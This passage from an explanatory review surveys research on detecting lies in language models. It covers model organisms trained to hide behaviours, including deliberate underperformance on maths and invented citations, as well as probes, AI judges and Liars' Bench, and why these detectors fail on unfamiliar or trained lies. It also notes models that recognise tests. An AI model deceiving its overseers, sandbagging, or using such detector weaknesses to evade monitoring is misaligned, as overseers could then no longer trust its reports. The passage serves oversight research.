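Role-play can also look like deceit. In one item from MASK, a set of honesty tests for AI models, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is covering up a security breach beneath the White House. The president asks whether the documents there are still secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, but it also wrote stage directions such as "I snap to attention". An actor who speaks false lines on stage is not lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test that helped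 make the Goldowsky-Dill probe well known has the same weakness, since its prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha.

A prompt can even change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it was mistaken rather than lying when it said so.

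Smith and colleagues go through five ways around these problems:

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish the belief, and decide whether fiction counts |
| Label replies by the chain of thought | Today's models usually write down a plan to deceive | A detector may learn to recognise only the plans that models write down |
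| Train a known belief into the model | Researchers know what they tried to teach | They still have to find out whether the model believes it |
| Study deception in real use | A model's actions can contradict its words | There are more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in real use |
| Hope that detectors built on simple lies also catch strategic ones | This kind of hope has paid off elsewhere in machine learning | Without clear examples of strategic deception, nobody can check |

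They consider the workarounds valuable but do not think any of them fully solves the problem. A detector that looks for false statements would also miss deception by true ones. Mary, for example, answered a question about her former boyfriend by saying, truthfully, that he had been ill with mononucleosis. She would pass until someone asked her directly whether she had seen him.

### From instructed lies to trained ones

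In a June 2026 study for the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney and colleagues combined training with the chain of thought. They first surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. One model had learned to treat its user as a woman, but in new situations it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

They then trained 13 model organisms of their own, covering seven hidden behaviours on two closely related Qwen models. Some invent academic citations about AI safety, for example, and others deliberately do badly at maths questions in English. To make each one, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour and collected a model's replies under those instructions. Another model tidied up the replies, and the researchers then trained the first model on them without the instructions.

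One of these organisms believes that its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that it needs the feminine form "allée". When asked directly whether it thinks the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and then does so. The translation is good evidence of a real belief because the belief affects a task unrelated to lying. In indirect tests like this one, the organisms behaved as if they held the gender belief 60% of the time on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one.

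The study compared four detectors. Three of them do not read the model's reasoning:

| Detector | What it uses | Median balanced accuracy, instructed lies → trained lies | AUC, instructed lies → trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "yes" or "no" to "did you lie in the last message?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
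| Unrelated questions | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The fourth detector, an AI judge that also reads the chain of thought, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies.

Two of the three detectors in the table did little or no better than guessing when the lies came from training. All four detectors had worked well on instructed lies across 31 models, and generally did better on the more capable ones, so a developer who saw only those results might have expected any of them to catch a model with a hidden goal.

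The AUCs, which do not depend on a threshold, are less discouraging. The researchers had set each threshold using harmless requests, and those thresholds evidently did not suit questions about hidden behaviour. Part of the failure therefore came from bad thresholds rather than a missing signal. An auditor with no examples of the model's lies would have the same difficulty choosing a threshold.

To test whether training caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions about gender without training it on them. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions again scored at or near chance, so they seem to fail on this type of lie whether the model is trained to tell it or only instructed to. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training weakened the signal this probe uses.

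The judge succeeded partly because of how the researchers chose the lies. To make sure that a model was lying, they kept only conversations in which its reasoning clearly showed that it believed the opposite of what it said. The judge then read that same reasoning. Field studies of the polygraph have a similar bias when they rely on confessions that the test helped to produce.

Any study of this kind has the same problem to some degree. To use a lie as a test case, researchers have to show that the model believes otherwise, and showing that is itself a form of lie detection. The test therefore leaves out any lies that no method can expose.

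The judge also depends on written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53 on instructed lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.84 on the same lies, the study's clearest case of reading activations working better than reading text.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better on such organisms with their larger probe, reaching a median AUC of 0.91, compared with the earlier AUC of 0.75. The earlier balanced accuracy of 0.52 is a different measure and is not comparable with their result. However, they too kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the chain of thought, so their result does not show how well the probe would detect lies that leave no trace there.

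The probe clearly failed on only one model, which does badly at maths on purpose. The researchers argue that the probe was right, because the model may not believe that it has this goal when merely asked about it. The AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 after they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation. That is reasonable evidence for their explanation, and a second method of reading activations supported it. But the model's chain of thought had indicated that these denials were lies, so two kinds of evidence about the same statements disagreed. If researchers side with the probe whenever this happens, they have no way to show that it is wrong.

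Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors on models that had learned to evade them. People can use countermeasures to make lie detection less accurate, which is a reason to expect lower accuracy on such models too.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

The study's implications for AI safety depend on whether one hopes only that a lie detector will be a useful tool among several, or also that it will support confident claims about what a model believes.

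Cooney and colleagues see a good argument for settling for the weak hope. The aim is to prevent harm, whatever the model believes, and a model might pursue a bad goal without being aware of it. Even a perfect lie detector would then miss the goal, because the model's denial would be sincere. The argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models would probably have to be aware of their goals. A model that followed a plan across thousands of separate conversations without being caught would need to know in most of them what it was trying to do, and a good detector could pick up that knowledge in any of those conversations.

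To test the weak hope, researchers need only show that a model organism misbehaves and that the detector helps to catch it, but to test the strong hope, they must prove what the organism believes.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach and that the weak one is still plausible. Their example of a strong claim requires a detector to leave less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has a goal of escaping. Suppose an auditor starts with even odds and the detector is equally good at catching lies and clearing truths. If the model denies the goal and the detector judges it truthful, the chance that it is lying is 1 minus the detector's balanced accuracy. The 0.91 that a probe reached on GLM-5.1's instructed lies would leave a 9% chance, and the 0.65 on trained lies would leave 35%. Asking the question in many different ways would help only if the detector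 made different mistakes each time.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

A detector that works well on one kind of lie may be responding to some feature of those lies other than their dishonesty. Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, makes it possible to check this with 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models in seven settings. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench*, it sorts the lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the false belief is about. In some settings the model is instructed to deceive, and in others it lies to avoid helping someone who says they want to cause harm.

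*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the benchmark's results and adds new ones. Probes trained on instructed lies performed close to chance in most settings when the threshold allowed them to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

In the hardest setting, a user who has stated a harmful purpose asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model says that it does not, although other tests show that it does. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's standard probe had an AUC of 0.12, meaning that it rated an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie 88% of the time. Reversing its scores would have made it a good detector, but an auditor would have to know already which replies were lies to see that the scores needed reversing.

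In the same setting, nearly all of Llama's lies were denials of knowledge, so a rule that treated every such denial as a lie had an AUC of 0.916. A detector could therefore get a high score by recognising the words "I do not know".

Al Zami and colleagues dealt with this by comparing replies with identical wording. On Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They built some of their detectors by asking a model to play deceptive and honest characters and comparing its activations in the two roles. When the wording was the same, their three main detectors of this type did no better on Llama and Qwen than random directions in activation space might.

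They also built a different type of detector. An AI assistant, Claude Opus, wrote 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details. After each question, the researchers inserted the same denial into the model's reply, then compared the model's activations for the two groups. This is in effect a concealed information test for AI models, since it looks for signs that the model knows what it says it does not. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

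That result is encouraging because a reader could not have separated those denials by their wording. But the control is incomplete because the questions differed, and a program that read only the questions could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time. The detectors were also far from ready for use. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed the detectors to flag only 1% of the honest replies in each setting, none of the six they tested caught half of the lies on any model.

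In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They varied the instructions to be honest or deceptive, the facts in the training examples, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance and the facts for less than 3%. They take this as a sign that the probes respond to an intention to deceive rather than to the subject of the lie.

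But the standard probe also flagged harmless fiction, and in one role-play test it flagged a true answer as deceptive. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and it answered truthfully when a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before its crashes. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe reacts when a model departs from what its role calls for, which in this case was a lie. Similarly, an innocent suspect can fail a polygraph because the accusation frightens him.

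Across ten sets of tests, the standard probe's AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with an average of 0.689. The best single replacement raised the average only to 0.721. Using the best specialised probe for each set raised it to 0.797, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, so this is an upper limit. They then wrote new tests for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and evasion. The probe for the matching type beat the standard one in 12 cases. Specialised probes may therefore be useful to an auditor who knows what kind of lie to expect.

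Their results also bear on whether deception has a single signature, a question that divided brain-imaging researchers. The 16 specialised probes fell into four groups, and the probes in each group tended to react to the same replies. This suggests that the model has several signals for deception, some shared by more than one type.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. They trained probes on one Liars' Bench setting, in which models were instructed to deceive about simple facts. On new examples of the same kind, probes that read only the text reached an AUC of 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts. Adding one layer of activations raised the AUC to 0.98. With activations, 100 transcripts were enough to reach 0.92.

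Greater access to the models helped much less with unfamiliar lies. With the most data and full access, the average AUC was 0.99 for familiar lies and 0.67 for unfamiliar ones. On multiple-choice questions that the models answered wrongly to avoid helping with something harmful, the probes for Llama and Mistral did slightly worse than guessing. On those questions, the probes did best with the text and word probabilities, and adding activations made them worse. More training data also usually reduced accuracy on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues think the extra information lets a probe adapt too closely to the lies it has seen. The program that Loconte and colleagues trained on human statements also did worse when the subject matter changed, although it read only words.

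Instructed lies may still be a better guide to other lies in models than they are in people. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a fact and a question about it, with either an instruction to deceive or only an incentive. A probe trained on the instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on the spontaneous ones, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. But when the task was to tell made-up answers from omissions, the probe trained on instructed lies recognised only 16% of the spontaneous made-up answers. The study covers one model, and another AI wrote the scenarios.

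### Whether only internal evidence can reveal dispositions

Despite these failures, some researchers believe that internal evidence is essential. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers models that recognise tests and behave well in them. More tests that such a model can recognise will not distinguish it from a trustworthy one, so the paper concludes that behaviour alone cannot verify dispositions and that testers also need access to the model's mechanism. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way if the occasion arises, such as a readiness to deceive developers when that would benefit the model.

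The premise is hard to dispute, and it is more than theoretical because Anthropic has evidence that its models recognise tests. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) uses Aristotle's idea of character to reach a similar conclusion, arguing that a sample of outputs does not identify the disposition behind them. It calls studying mechanisms necessary but not sufficient.

The objection to the conclusion is that activations don't identify lies on their own. Researchers train a detector to connect them with lying by giving it labelled examples. They usually take the labels from what the model says under neutral conditions, what it writes in its reasoning or what it does. If behaviour cannot reveal what a model believes, these labels are unreliable, and so is any detector that learns from them.

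Smith and colleagues' view of belief strengthens the objection. They hold that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. On this view, a model's activations could be good evidence of a belief, but the final test would still be how the model behaves, including in situations nobody has tried.

The objection is too strong if it assumes every label comes from behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues also accept that a model believes something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, or if the model could not have succeeded in training without learning it. Still, researchers usually have to look at the model's behaviour to find out whether it took in the evidence or learned from the training.

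Behaviour is more informative in some situations than in others. Radiologists learned what tumours look like on a scan from patients whose tumours surgeons had removed, and they can now find one in a patient who has no symptoms. Similarly, a detector could learn from lies that a model has no reason to hide, then help detect lies that a model's behaviour does not reveal. This works only if the two kinds of lie look alike inside the model, and the tests on unfamiliar lies show that they may not.

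Defenders of internal evidence can also point to experiments that change the activations. Luikham found the direction that separated deceptive from honest replies, then added it to the model's activations or subtracted it. In scenarios with an incentive to leave something out, the omission score averaged 50 out of 100. It rose to 76 when he added the direction derived from instructed lies and fell to 17 when he subtracted it. In the few scenarios where the model had made something up, subtracting the direction made 97% of the replies honest, but random directions did the same for 35%, so the 97% figure would be misleading without that comparison.

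This is strong evidence that the direction influences deception, which a correlation could not provide. It is weaker evidence that the detector works, because the directions that changed behaviour most came from the last token of the prompt, and a probe reading that token could barely detect spontaneous lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.53. Luikham also had to judge the effect from the replies, so the experiment still depended on behaviour.

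Agreement between methods can also support a finding. If a flag from either of two detectors multiplies the odds of a lie by five, and the detectors make unrelated mistakes, two flags multiply the odds by 25. If they always make the same mistakes, the second flag adds nothing. Detectors that learned from the same labels are likely to share mistakes, so an auditor would do better to combine a probe with a very different source of evidence, such as the model's training history. Cooney and colleagues note that researchers choose test lies that at least one method can verify, and that those lies may be easier for other methods too. Methods could then agree more in tests than in real use.

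The last defence is that a detector can learn the right pattern from imperfect labels if there are enough of them and the mistakes are random. If 15% of labels were wrong, a perfect detector would appear to be right 85% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time would appear to be right 78% of the time (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15). Anyone who knew the rate of mistakes could correct for it. Luikham even suggests that imprecise labels may have helped the probe that learned from spontaneous lies, by making it harder for the probe to rely on peculiarities of the scenarios.

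Real labelling mistakes are seldom random. Cooney and colleagues used an AI model to check the labels for Llama's multiple-choice lies in Liars' Bench. Its judgements differed from 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels. If those judgements were all correct, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77 when measured against the original labels. If researchers label every piece of role-play as a lie, more data will only make the detector better at recognising role-play. Most of the mistakes that Smith and colleagues describe are systematic in this way, so averaging cannot remove them.

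The causal experiments are the most convincing of the three defences, but they do not make internal evidence independent of behaviour. They support using internal evidence where behaviour is uninformative, as with two identical denials of which only one is a lie. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms of AI models, also says that good results on a limited set of tests do not establish the mechanism behind them. But it describes behavioural methods as essential, partly because researchers can use them to find which behaviours deserve a closer look.

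### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Some criticisms of human lie detection apply less to models. Critics of brain scans want each lie compared with a truth that is equally memorable, tempting and worrying, which is nearly impossible to arrange with people. Researchers can come much closer with models, because they can record and repeat everything and can make one copy with a secret and one without. When a detector responds to wording or role-play rather than to lying, they can find the fault and run a better test within days, whereas the confounds in the playing-card experiment were still in dispute years later.

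In other ways, people are easier to study than language models. Smith and colleagues point out that observers can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they know roughly what it wants. If a hungry dog walks past a cupboard, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. Nobody is as sure what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything, so its actions reveal less about its beliefs. A model's beliefs are also less stable than a person's. A suspect who gives a false name still knows his real one, but a sentence in the instructions may change what Gemini believes it is.

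A model's account of itself can be unreliable even when the model has no hidden behaviour. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that it did not have, and it confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in no more than 2.5%. People sometimes make false confessions too, but usually under pressure, whereas Llama made them when simply asked. Any detector that asks a model whether it lied could be unreliable for the same reason.

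Another possibility is that a model's deceptions share no internal pattern. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because each one results from its search for good moves. They do not think today's language models work quite this way, but a future model might, and a probe would then have no general pattern to detect.

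Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about models that act as agents, because agents take more actions that can be compared with their words than models in conversation do. If a coding agent says it never opened a forbidden file, an auditor can check the computer's logs, much as Granhag and Hartwig's interviewers compare a suspect's story with the fingerprints on the briefcase.
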